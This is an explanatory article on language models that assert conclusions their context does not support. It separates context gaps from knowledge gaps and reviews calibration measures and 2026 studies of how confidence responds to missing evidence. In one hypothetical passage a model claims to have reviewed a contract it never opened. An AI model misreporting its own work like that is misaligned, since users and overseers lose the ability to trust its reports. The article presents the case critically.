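# Confident assertion from limited context in language models, and its effects in extended dialogue

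## What a model has to go on, and when a claim exceeds it

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models to answer people's messages. A common failure of these models is confident assertion from limited context, which means giving a firm answer when the conversation does not contain enough information to settle the question. For example, a user asks how long a job will take but leaves out a condition that changes the figure, and the model replies with a single number and no reservation. That number may follow correctly from everything the user wrote and still be wrong. In a long conversation, the error can affect later replies, because the model reads its earlier replies before writing each new one.

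### What a model reads, and what it brings along

A model's *context* is everything it can read when it writes a reply. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines it in terms of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model takes in and puts out. According to *Context windows*, Anthropic's documentation for its current models, the context includes the system prompt, a block of instructions that a product's operator writes and the user usually never sees. It also includes the earlier messages from both sides, any documents and images, descriptions of the tools the model can use (such as web search), whatever those tools returned, and the reply in progress. The largest context windows among these models hold a million tokens, about the length of several novels.

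A model has details of the user's situation only if someone typed them or a tool fetched them. These include things a colleague would already know, such as which project "the report" belongs to or that the deadline moved last week. Anthropic warns developers against instructions that falsely assume shared context. Messages the user typed can also be lost, because some chat interfaces discard the oldest ones once the context window fills and others replace them with a summary.

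The model also draws on what it learned in training, which has two main stages. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, and a learning procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and produces a "base model" with broad information. In post-training, developers prepare the base model for use by training it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) and by rewarding some outputs and penalising others (reinforcement learning). When the rewards are based on people's preferences among outputs, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

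An answer can draw on the context, on the weights, or on both. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, questions about a paragraph on an American football final, sometimes with the paragraph and sometimes without it. When asked which team represented the AFC in that game, the model answered "Denver Broncos" either way, so the weights were enough. When asked what "AFC" stands for, it answered "American Football Conference" with the paragraph, but without it gave an answer about Asian football on every try. That is a valid reading of the letters, and nothing in the question alone showed that it was the wrong one.

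### How confidence appears, and what calibration means

Users see a model's confidence mostly through its wording. For example, "probably around 3 hours" expresses doubt that "It will take 3 hours" does not. A model can also give a number, such as "I am 90 percent sure", usually because someone asked for one. *Stated confidence* covers both the wording and the number.

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so that after "It will take" the token "3" might get 0.95 and "about" 0.03. As van Buuren points out, these probabilities describe the next token and leave out the probability that belongs to alternative answers. The 0.95 is therefore not a measure of the model's confidence in its answer. For example, "3 hours" and "three hours" split the probability of the same answer, and once a reply has begun with one answer, every later token can have a high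 probability. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that providers often hide these probabilities. Researchers therefore also use a cruder measure, asking the same question, say, ten times and counting how often the answers agree. This measure can mislead too, because the answers to the AFC question all agreed and were wrong.

These signals need not match each other or what a reader takes from them. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked speakers of seven languages to read answers containing hedging phrases and mark the lowest and highest confidence each phrase conveyed to them. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language, and Japanese readers rated the most confident phrases lower than other readers did. The team then compared token probabilities,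 agreement across repeated answers, stated percentages and hedges in 23 open models, and found that these signals did not match. The models were small to medium-sized, so the size of the mismatch may differ in the largest chat products, but the phrases will still be vague there because the vagueness comes from how readers interpret them.

The standard for judging any of these signals is *calibration*, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives fifty answers at 80 percent confidence and forty are right, it is calibrated at that level. If thirty are right, its accuracy is 60 percent and it is overconfident by 20 points. Calibration in this sense applies only to a batch of answers, not to a single one.

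Good calibration on a mix of complete and incomplete questions, or on complete questions alone, is weak evidence that a model is well calibrated when a detail is missing. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model answers 100 questions, each with a stated confidence of 90 percent. It gets 79 of the 80 complete questions right, and 11 of the 20 that leave out something that matters. Its calibration looks perfect because it got 90 right overall, but it was right on only 55 percent of the incomplete questions.

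### The snowball problem

A school arithmetic problem in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) shows how an answer can go wrong in this way without any error in reasoning. The paper splits complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user reveals over several messages. In this problem, Jay is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister. He can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The question is how long it will take him to have 60.

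In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then mentions the sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60, and finally the melting, each in a separate message. The model can't calculate an answer until the fourth message, which gives the target. It can then divide 60 by 20 to get 3. If it answers "It will take 3 hours" at this point, the answer looks certain, but the user hasn't yet mentioned the melting.

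Then the user adds that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes. That makes 8 an hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour instead of 20 and needs 5 hours to reach 60.

In its first answer, the model took both figures from the user and divided them correctly, but it wrongly assumed that the rate and the target were the whole problem.

Gaps of this sort are probably harder to notice than gaps that stop the calculation. *QuestBench* (2025) tests models on logic, planning and arithmetic problems that each lack exactly one necessary piece of information, and the model has to pick the question that would supply it. Models had difficulty with this even when they could solve the complete version. But a solver who lacks a necessary value may at least get stuck, which doesn't happen with Jay's first four messages.

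### A definition

A reply shows the failure when it meets three conditions together:

- the model asserts a conclusion;
- it presents that conclusion as settled;
- it lacks sufficient context for it.

A clarifying question ("Do any of them melt or break?") falls outside the definition because it asserts no conclusion. "3 hours, if he doesn't lose any" also falls outside it, because it states the assumption behind the same arithmetic. The definition applies whether or not the conclusion is true. If Jay's snowballs had stayed frozen, "3 hours" would have been right, but the model would have had no better grounds for it. Lucky or half-informed answers like this are common. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that leading models of the time answered correctly in 35 to 62 percent of cases where the supplied text was insufficient. Some of those answers came from the models'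 weights, which is not a fault, since a user who asks for the capital of France has supplied all the context the question needs.

Most of the difficulty is in defining "sufficient". Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if some answer is plausible given the information in it and, where several answers are plausible, the context also allows a reader to tell them apart. Their example is the question of which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, since there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the context sufficient, because no train runs from Texas to France. One attraction of this definition is that a reader can judge whether a claim exceeds its context without knowing whether the claim is true. When the team tested Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge of sufficiency on 115 hand-labelled cases, it agreed with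 the labels 93 percent of the time.

Context can be sufficient for an answer even if further facts could overturn it. Joren and colleagues write that it is "almost certain" that Ali lives in France, although Ali might be a Texan on holiday, reading a French timetable. If sufficiency meant ruling out every such possibility, no model or person could ever assert anything, so the definition should require no more than near certainty. How certain an answer must be depends on what it is for. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025), which tests methods for detecting insufficient information, attributes some of its own poor results to test sets that do not share one idea of sufficiency, and to the notion being partly subjective.

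Even the complete snowball problem doesn't fully determine the answer. The answer of 5 hours assumes that the snowballs melt at a steady rate. If Jay instead finishes a snowball every three minutes and they melt in pairs every quarter-hour, he has 57 after 4 hours 45 minutes and first reaches 60 at 4 hours 54 minutes. The difference doesn't matter for a snowball fight or a school exercise. Context is sufficient when it determines the answer closely enough for the purpose, and by that measure it becomes sufficient only with the fifth message.

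### What a silent assumption costs

A *silent assumption* is a missing detail that the model fills in without saying so. A little probability theory shows how much confidence it can wrongly add. Let x be the context, z the missing detail and y the answer. Then:

p(y|x) = sum over z of p(z|x) × p(y|x,z)

Here p(y|x) is the probability of the answer given only what the context contains. It is the average of the answer's probability under each possible value of the missing detail, weighted by how probable each value is. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, base their method on an average of this form. They generate several clarifications of an unclear question, have the model answer under each, and average the results. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification would be that the country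 is the United States.

A model that picks one z without saying so reports p(y|x,z) as if it were p(y|x). In Jay's case, using invented numbers, suppose that after the fourth message there is a 0.6 chance that nothing else matters and a 0.4 chance that something does, such as melting, breakage or a break for lunch. Suppose also that "3 hours" is right with probability 0.99 if nothing else matters and 0.01 if something does. The overall probability that "3 hours" is right is then 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598, or about 0.6. A model that assumes nothing else matters, without stating that assumption, expresses 99 percent confidence in an answer that has about a 60 percent chance of being right.

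Hou and colleagues then split the uncertainty into the part due to the unclear question and what remains once the question is clear. They measure it by entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome ranges from 0 bits for a certainty to 1 bit for a fair coin. On the invented numbers, the uncertainty about whether "3 hours" is right is 0.97 bits. Once z is fixed, 0.08 bits remain on average. The other 0.89 bits, more than nine-tenths of the total, are due to the missing detail. A model with better arithmetic could reduce only the 0.08 bits, and removing the rest requires finding out about the melting.

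The 0.6 depends on how the question arrives as well as on what it contains. When an exam problem ends after giving the target of 60, the chance that nothing else matters is close to 1, and answering "3 hours" without qualification is reasonable. The answer should be less confident when the same words come from a user who has been sending one fragment after another.

In van Buuren's account, a model under incomplete context acts as an "implicit imputer". Imputation is the statistical term for filling in missing data. A statistician does this in a separate, visible step and repeats it several times, so that the spread of the results shows how much the gap matters. A language model fills the gap and produces the answer in one pass, without running through the possible values of z and choosing one. It leaves no explicit record of what it filled in, so a user who reads "3 hours" sees no sign of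 the assumption.

Sometimes the model has only one value of z available. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. If a model's training covered both films, giving a single name commits it to one reading when it could have considered the other. If its training covered only the later film, it has only one answer to give. Tang and colleagues argue that the two situations call for different responses, which seems right when choosing a remedy. But a flat "Scarlett Johansson" is equally misleading in both cases to a user who meant the older film.

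### Limited relative to the question

Context is limited, whatever its length, when it lacks information needed to answer the question. Jay's four messages run to a few dozen words, and one more sentence would give the model enough to answer. If a user pastes in a two-hundred-page contract and asks whether a notice of termination was in time, the context is still insufficient if the file doesn't include the date of the notice.

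Joren and colleagues found that adding more text can do little to make a context sufficient. They took three collections of questions that come with source texts and checked how often the texts were sufficient at different lengths. Going from 2,000 tokens to 6,000 made a modest difference, and going from 6,000 to 10,000 made almost none. In one collection, each question requires combining several facts and came with 20 passages of supporting text, but 55 percent of the questions still lacked sufficient context. For those questions, the extra passages were on the right topic but didn't supply the missing information.

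*When More Data Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of personalised shopping recommendations, defines sufficiency as the smallest set of context that covers what matters to the customer's current request. Beyond that, more material is redundant or starts to interfere. Anthropic's documentation also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows. A model can then miss a detail in its context, which is a different fault from having insufficient context because the model had the information it needed and failed to use it.

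## How this differs from hallucination in a single query

*Hallucination* usually means false or unsupported content that a language model presents as fact. In a typical case, a user asks a single question about a date the model never learned, and the model replies with an invented one. A confident answer from limited context can look the same to the user, but in that case the model lacks context rather than a learned fact.

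### Two kinds of gap

The Open Data Institute in Britain found both problems in replies from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The model told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant is available in Scotland, which is false. It also told a small charity to follow the standard deadline for Self Assessment, a British tax return system, without asking about the charity's legal form, which affects which return it must file and when.

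A model that had learned the grant's rules, or looked them up, would have given the right answer. But it could not have learned from its training the legal form of the charity that was asking, so someone at the charity had to supply that.

The grant answer shows a *knowledge gap*, where the answer exists but the model doesn't have it. The tax answer shows a *context gap*, where the right answer depends on a detail that only the user, a file or a later event can supply. A model that had memorised every published fact would get the grant right, but it would still have to guess about the charity, and it could still answer "3 hours" to the snowball problem before the user mentioned the melting.

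Sometimes nobody has the missing detail yet. If a user asks whether tomorrow's train will be late, a better memory won't settle it and neither will asking the user, so the best answer is a probability.

Not all research distinguishes the two gaps. *Knowing What's Missing* describes the confident responses that models often give when a supplied text is insufficient as "unfaithful or hallucinated". That usage is defensible, since an answer based on an invented detail is unsupported, but it covers two faults that need different checks and different repairs.

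A checker can catch an error caused by a knowledge gap by comparing the answer with a reliable source. An error caused by a context gap can pass that check. For example, anyone who looked up the deadline that Qwen3-32B gave the charity would find that it exists. To catch this kind of error, the checker has to read the conversation for anything that establishes the charity's legal form. The checker needs to know the subject well enough to notice that legal form matters, but doesn't need to know the right answer.

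More training data or a web search can close a knowledge gap. A search wouldn't have helped the charity much, and might have made the reply worse by adding links to official pages about the wrong deadline. The model needed to ask about the charity's legal form or say what it was assuming. Knowledge still helps, because a model that has learned how legal form affects tax returns is better able to notice that this detail is missing and ask for it, even though it can't infer the detail from that knowledge.

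### How testers measure guessing

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a regularly updated measure of how often models guess on single queries. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. An automated agent wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each question has a short, exact answer. The models get no documents or tools, and are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

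A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty and gives no figure counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is then:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

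The denominator leaves out the questions the model got right, so the rate describes what a model does when it fails to produce the correct answer.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed wrongly 59 percent of the time when it lacked the answer, and GPT-6.2 Sol 55 percent, both at their maximum effort setting. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, were both at 50 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore guessed wrongly more often than its predecessor, even though it scored higher on the firm's overall index of capability.

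A hallucination rate of 59 percent doesn't mean that 59 percent of a model's answers are wrong. Readers can calculate the share of wrong answers from the hallucination rate and the benchmark's main score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Claude Opus 5.5 had a score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50 percent, which implies that about 65 percent of its answers were correct, 17 percent were wrong, and the rest were abstentions or partial answers. Gemini 4 Argon had about 48 percent correct and only 2 percent wrong. A user might prefer Opus if they can check the answers and Argon if they can't.

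Greater knowledge doesn't guarantee a low hallucination rate either, and a model that abstained every time would have a rate of zero. On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 percent, and a score of 67. It must therefore have answered about 12 percent of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21 percent it didn't get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, as its name suggests, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the same leaderboard, at 8 percent.

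Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, uses fewer questions, closer to what the public might ask. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark, staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They hand-marked the replies to 22 questions, which ranged from simple factual queries to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They checked whether the replies were accurate, up to date, open about sources and uncertainty, consistent from day to day, and balanced on civic matters.

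The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main misinformation about the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated information as current, and one failed to give a coherent answer. Several also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations.

### Why the scores say little about missing context

AA-Omniscience can't measure context gaps because Jackson and colleagues deliberately removed them. They required each question to have a single correct answer and to contain all the context needed to reach it, and their agent revised or discarded draft questions that didn't meet these requirements.

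One draft asked, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Many cases have, and a law student would probably name *Hadley v Baxendale*, the leading English case, decided in 1854. The revised question asks for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The agent discarded another draft, about a copper mine's output at a given copper price, because it was too ambiguous to repair. This is good practice for a test of memory, because a model shouldn't be marked wrong for failing to guess which case was meant. But users often send questions like those first drafts, and the published rates don't measure how models respond to them.

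*Knowing What's Missing* uses the opposite procedure. To test whether models notice that a text is insufficient, it first removes the questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly without any text, because a model that already had the answer from training could treat an insufficient text as sufficient. In one collection, this reduced the number of questions from 7,405 to 2,291. Each test filters out the gap that the other measures, so a good result on one doesn't show that a model would do well on the other.

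A model with a 4 percent hallucination rate may not be careful about missing context. Training a model to hold back on obscure facts might make it more cautious in general. But a model could abstain whenever its memory is poor and still fill in missing details silently, because it may remember the relevant facts well even when context is missing. The standard tax deadline, for example, is easy to remember. The instruction to abstain is another reason for doubt, because users seldom include one.

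Full Fact's questions come closer. When a chatbot gives England's rule to someone who might live in Wales, the reply has a context gap, because the user never mentioned where they live. It may also have a knowledge gap, if the model never learned that the rules differ. This mixed case is unusually easy to remedy, because the UK has only four nations and a model that has learned all the rules can list them without asking where the user lives. A consistency test doesn't reliably expose the fault, since a chatbot that always assumes the user lives in England will answer consistently.

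### Hard cases

The distinction is clear enough for the grant and the charity. Other cases are harder to place.

AA-Omniscience counts a lucky guess as correct, so luck lowers a model's hallucination rate. In an invented example, a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, abstains on 20 and guesses on 20. If every guess is wrong, its rate is 20 out of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 50 percent. If five guesses are right, the rate is 15 out of 35, or 43 percent, although the model guessed just as often. Checking answers against the facts can't reveal that those five were guesses. When the gap is in the context, a reader can at least see that the conversation never supplied the detail the answer depends on. A correct guess should therefore be classified by whether the model lacked knowledge or context.

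A question with a false premise usually involves a knowledge gap. *Knowing What's Missing* uses test collections that include a question about why the UK banned guns. The UK banned most handguns but not all guns, and a model with the relevant facts can correct the premise without asking the user anything. When the premise concerns the user's own life, the model may lack the context to check it. A user who asks "Why did my sister ignore my message?" assumes that she saw it and chose not to reply, which no public source can confirm. If the model explains her motives, it is relying on the user's assumption to fill a context gap.

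The kind of information gap a model faces can also change over time. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its own articles about that material. Once an article is out, a model with web search can find the correction. Before that, there may be no published answer, and the model would need other evidence or would have to say that it couldn't tell.

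A document that nearly answers the question is even harder to judge. In an example from *Knowing What's Missing*, the question is how much Metallica earned from its 2004 tour. The text reports that the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million "thanks to" the tour. A model judged the text insufficient on one run, because the figure covers all the band's earnings, and sufficient on another. The official label is "sufficient". The stricter reading seems better for accounting, since a band also earns money from records, but a casual reader may only want a rough idea. *Knowing What's Missing* treats sufficiency as a spectrum, from strict literal matching to ordinary inference, and lets the person running the test choose how strict to be.

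This case is also mixed. The exact tour income is presumably recorded somewhere, and a search might find it, but a search is unnecessary if the user only wants to know what the article supports. The model can avoid the problem by reporting that the band earned $43.1 million in 2004 and that the article attributes the rise to the tour.

An unspoken assumption is sensible when the context makes it nearly certain, or when a wrong one would do little harm and the user can easily spot it. If a user in France asks how far Lyon is from Paris, a reply in kilometres assumes that they want metric units. This is very likely right, and the word "kilometres" makes the assumption visible, so a user who wanted miles can convert the figure. If someone asks in French when their tax return is due, the model might assume that they live in France, but they could live in Belgium, Switzerland or Quebec, and a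 date alone doesn't show where it applies.

When a model states its assumption openly, its claim no longer depends on the missing context, but the model may still get the facts wrong. "If the charity is a trust, its return is due on this date" is a general claim about the law, so a checker can compare it with an official source without knowing what this charity is. If the date is wrong, the reply contains an ordinary hallucination, even though the assumption was stated.

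A blanket disclaimer helps the user much less. Suppose the model has the contract file that doesn't give the date of the termination notice, and it replies, "I'm not a lawyer and I can make mistakes. Your notice was in time." The verdict still presents an unsettled matter as settled. The model would probably have given the same disclaimer if the file had included the date, so the disclaimer is no evidence about whether this verdict is reliable. It also doesn't mention the missing date, so the user has no reason to look for it.

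Suppose instead that the model never opened the contract, perhaps because the tool for reading files failed, but replies that it has reviewed the contract and the notice was in time. The verdict has a context gap, because the model lacked the contents of a file that might have settled the question. The claim to have reviewed the contract is a false statement of fact, and so a hallucination. Correcting it requires neither a better memory nor a question to the user, because the record of tool calls already shows that nothing opened the file. The model should open the file or report the failure. A user who sees only the chat window may not have access to that record, and a verdict that turns out to be correct would give them no reason to look for it.

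### Whether a model asserts anything

Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that one must assert something only if one knows it. One of his arguments uses a lottery. Before the result is out, it seems wrong to tell a friend flatly that their ticket has lost, even if the chance of winning is one in a million. Williamson concludes that a high probability isn't enough, because the speaker doesn't know the ticket has lost. The rule also explains why "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds odd, and why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any assertion.

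Other philosophers require only that a speaker have adequate grounds for an assertion. In "Norms of Assertion" (2007), Jennifer Lackey argues, roughly, that speakers should assert only what it is reasonable for them to believe. She describes a teacher who privately rejects evolution but teaches it because she recognises that the evidence supports it. On most accounts the teacher doesn't know what she teaches, because she doesn't believe it, yet she seems to do nothing wrong in asserting it.

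Both rules forbid answering "3 hours" without qualification when there is a 40 percent chance that something else matters, even if the answer turns out to be true. They differ when the speaker has good grounds for a false conclusion. Suppose Ali, who took a train from Paris to Marseille, is a Texan on holiday. Someone who asserts that Ali lives in France breaks Williamson's rule, because nobody can know a falsehood, although Williamson can still excuse the speaker as reasonable. The assertion is acceptable under Lackey's rule, which is closer to sufficient context because neither depends on where Ali actually lives.

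Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (1986, published as a short book in 2005) distinguishes bullshit from lying by the speaker's attitude to the truth. A liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true. Frankfurt thought bullshit was hard to avoid when people have to talk about things they know little about. A chatbot that replies to every message is in a similar position.

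The comparison fits some of the evidence poorly. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon answered about 48 percent of the questions correctly and 2 percent incorrectly. If it had abstained at random, the questions it skipped should have been about as easy for it as the ones it answered. It would then have got around 96 percent right by answering everything, far above the 79 percent of the most accurate model on the leaderboard. Argon much more likely abstained mainly where it would have been wrong, which a model completely insensitive to truth would not do. Indifference is also a strange description of the snowball answer, given its correct arithmetic.

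A more basic objection is that a language model may not assert anything, in which case it can't break a rule of assertion any more than a parrot can. On many accounts, asserting something means committing oneself to it, and the speaker must be able to answer for it and take it back. A model may have no beliefs to express and no standing to be held responsible. Lackey's example of the teacher shows that a proper assertion may not need belief, but the teacher can still answer for what she tells her class. The company that runs the chatbot can be held responsible, but nobody there has read or endorsed the particular sentence.

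If the objection is right, words such as "dishonest" and "bullshit" don't strictly apply to the model, but the difference between the two gaps doesn't depend on those words. A printed bus timetable asserts nothing on these accounts either, but a passenger can find that one of its times is wrong, or that it doesn't show whether the bus runs on Sundays. Similarly, "asserts a conclusion" can mean that the model produces a sentence an ordinary reader would take as a statement of fact. The model would then have given the charity a firm deadline, with nothing in the conversation to establish that the deadline was the charity's own.

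## Whether stated confidence falls when information is missing

Researchers can test whether a model's confidence depends on its context by asking the same question with progressively less evidence and comparing the fall in confidence with the fall in accuracy. Suppose a model answers correctly 90 percent of the time with a full paragraph and 30 percent of the time without the key sentence. Its confidence should also drop by about 60 points. Most calibration tests can't check this because they present each question with only one set of information.

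Four studies from 2026 varied how much information models had. Two report that confidence stays high while accuracy collapses, and one reports that confidence falls sensibly. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because confidence can fall when information is missing and still fall far too little.

### Two calibration scores and what they miss

Researchers often summarise calibration with the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. They sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, usually ten (0 to 10 percent, 10 to 20 percent and so on). In each group they take the gap between accuracy and average confidence, ignoring its sign. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more influence:

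ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The *Brier score* works on single answers. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. At 90 percent confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the Brier sum and a wrong one adds 0.81.

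In an invented example, three models each answer 100 questions twice. Each model gets 90 right with the full paragraph and 30 right without the key sentence. The models differ only in the confidence they state.

| Confidence with full paragraph | Confidence with sentence cut | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 30% | 0 | 0.15 |

The model that always states 60 percent has a perfect ECE because it gets 120 of its 200 answers right, yet its confidence doesn't change when the sentence is missing. The Brier score does distinguish it from the model that states 90 percent with the sentence and 30 percent without it, but a reader who saw only its Brier score of 0.24 couldn't tell whether the model had ignored missing evidence or just faced hard questions.

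Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, prove that the problem is general. They split the squared error between a model's confidence and its true chance of success into two parts. The first is the error in the model's average confidence on each problem, and the second is the error in how its confidence changes when the evidence for that problem changes. A model that always states its average success rate on a problem is perfectly calibrated, but the second part of its error remains in full. In the invented example, that part is 0.09, the difference between 0.24 and 0.15.

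In addition to ordinary calibration, Li and colleagues therefore require that confidence change by as much as the chance of success does when evidence is added or removed.

### How far confidence falls

Three of the studies allow a rough check of that requirement.

Van Buuren took the AFC question and 399 others from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o mini was given the whole passage, the first 50, 30 or 10 percent of it, or none of it, and answered each question ten times at each level. Van Buuren defines confidence as the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, so the model never stated a number. The clearest results come from 148 questions on which all ten answers agreed when the model had the passage and varied when it didn't.

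*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Each model chose an option and stated how confident it was. The team then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that choice as correct.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on 45 fictional cases written for the study, each presented in three prompt formats. The model had to decide whether a patient's cognitive problems came from an Alzheimer-type disorder or from depression, and state its confidence from 0 to 100. Some cases were clear, some mixed signs of both conditions, and some left out useful information, such as a relative's account or cognitive test results. Of the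 135 trials, 108 had a right answer.

The table compares the falls. The last column would read 10 if confidence fell exactly as much as accuracy.

| Model | What changed | Accuracy | Confidence | Points of confidence lost per 10 points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Passage removed | 100% → 5% | 100% → 52% (agreement) | 5 |
| GPT-5 | Correct option removed | 83% → 19% | 81% → 69% | 2 |
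| GPT-4o | Correct option removed | 78% → 38% | 91% → 86% | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Correct option removed | 75% → 16% | 91% → 97% | None (it rose) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Details missing | 100% → 94% | 84% → 73% | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Conflicting signs | 100% → 86% | 84% → 78% | 4 |

In four of the six rows, confidence fell, but by half the required amount or less. The 19, which looks like a large overreaction, depends on two wrong answers out of 36. GPT-4.1 nano usually got the diagnosis right even with details missing, so these cases are weak evidence of what happens when the missing detail decides the answer. In most conditions the model got every answer right while stating 70 to 85 percent confidence, so it was underconfident.

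Nazzal's own headline figures are smaller. Missing details lowered confidence by 4.8 points, and conflicting signs didn't lower it measurably. These figures come from a regression that adjusts for how strongly the evidence in each case favoured one diagnosis. Leaving out a clue or adding an opposing one also weakens the evidence overall, and the adjustment removes that effect. Conflicting signs therefore had no measurable effect on confidence beyond making the case less one-sided.

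When moderately strong signs of Alzheimer's were mixed with signs of depression, GPT-4.1 nano was right in 4 of 9 trials, but its average confidence was 73 percent. The nine trials come from only three fictional cases, so the result suggests a possible weak spot to investigate, not a reliable error rate.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues describe their test as one of missing clinical information, but it left the description of the patient intact and removed only the right answer from the list of options. A doctor who worked out the diagnosis would want an option such as "none of these", and might reasonably think that "insufficient information" was false. This may partly explain why the models chose "insufficient information" only 16 to 38 percent of the time. It doesn't justify Llama-3-8B's average stated confidence, which rose to 97 percent when most of its choices were wrong.

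The same test gives a real example of the flaw in ECE. GPT-5 had a very good ECE of 0.04 when the correct option was on the list, but that score did not predict its ECE of 0.60 when the option was removed.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the complete questions, such as a note that the information "may be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis". GPT-4o's confidence fell by only about one point between no warning and the strongest one. By the standard of Li and colleagues, it should hardly have changed, because the warnings removed no information from the questions and GPT-4o's accuracy rose slightly, from 78 to 80 percent. The team's conclusion that GPT-4o failed to take uncertainty into account therefore seems too harsh.

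### More evidence, or the piece that decides

A model could pass a crude version of the test by stating lower confidence whenever the prompt is short. Li and colleagues ruled this out in their tests on MuSiQue, a collection of questions that each require several linked facts. Every version of the prompt included three paragraphs, except one with the question alone, and the team filled any gaps with unhelpful paragraphs on related topics.

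One question asks whom the first convert to Southeast Asia's most common religion appointed as arbitrator. Answering it takes three linked paragraphs. The first identifies the religion as Islam, the second identifies the convert as Ali, and the third names his arbitrator as Abu Musa Ashaari. The team had the model answer each version ten times to measure its chance of success. Separately, they asked it to reply A if the information was sufficient or S if it needed to seek more, and took the probability of A as its confidence.

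When the model had the first two paragraphs but not the third, its average confidence on questions of this kind was 0.71 and its success rate was 0.06. Confidence rose with each useful paragraph, while success stayed near zero until the model had the last one. The missing information should be easier to notice here than in the case of the melting snowballs, because the question asks for an arbitrator and none of the paragraphs names one.

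Some cases in the team's two medical collections show the same pattern. In one, a two-day-old boy is vomiting bile and hasn't passed any stool. The diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. From the history alone, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B got this right in 2 of 10 attempts, with a confidence of 0.96. Adding an X-ray that showed an obstruction raised its success to 4 in 10 and its confidence to 0.99. After a biopsy found no nerve cells, the model was right every time, but its confidence was already too high to rise much further.

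Li and colleagues also asked the models to state their chance of success as a number, and measured how closely changes in that number followed changes in success as evidence was added. For Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stated confidence did respond to evidence, but loosely, with correlations of 0.25, 0.37 and 0.41 on the three collections, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

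This fault differs from general overconfidence. Measured by the probability of A, Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three collections, while Kimi K2.6 and the larger Qwen3.8-27B were underconfident on all three. Subtracting a fixed amount from every model's confidence would make some of them worse and wouldn't help any of them distinguish an X-ray from a biopsy.

### Three signals that can disagree

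The studies appear to conflict partly because they use "confidence" to mean different things. Nazzal measured a stated number, van Buuren measured agreement between repeated answers, and the 0.71 from Li and colleagues is a token probability.

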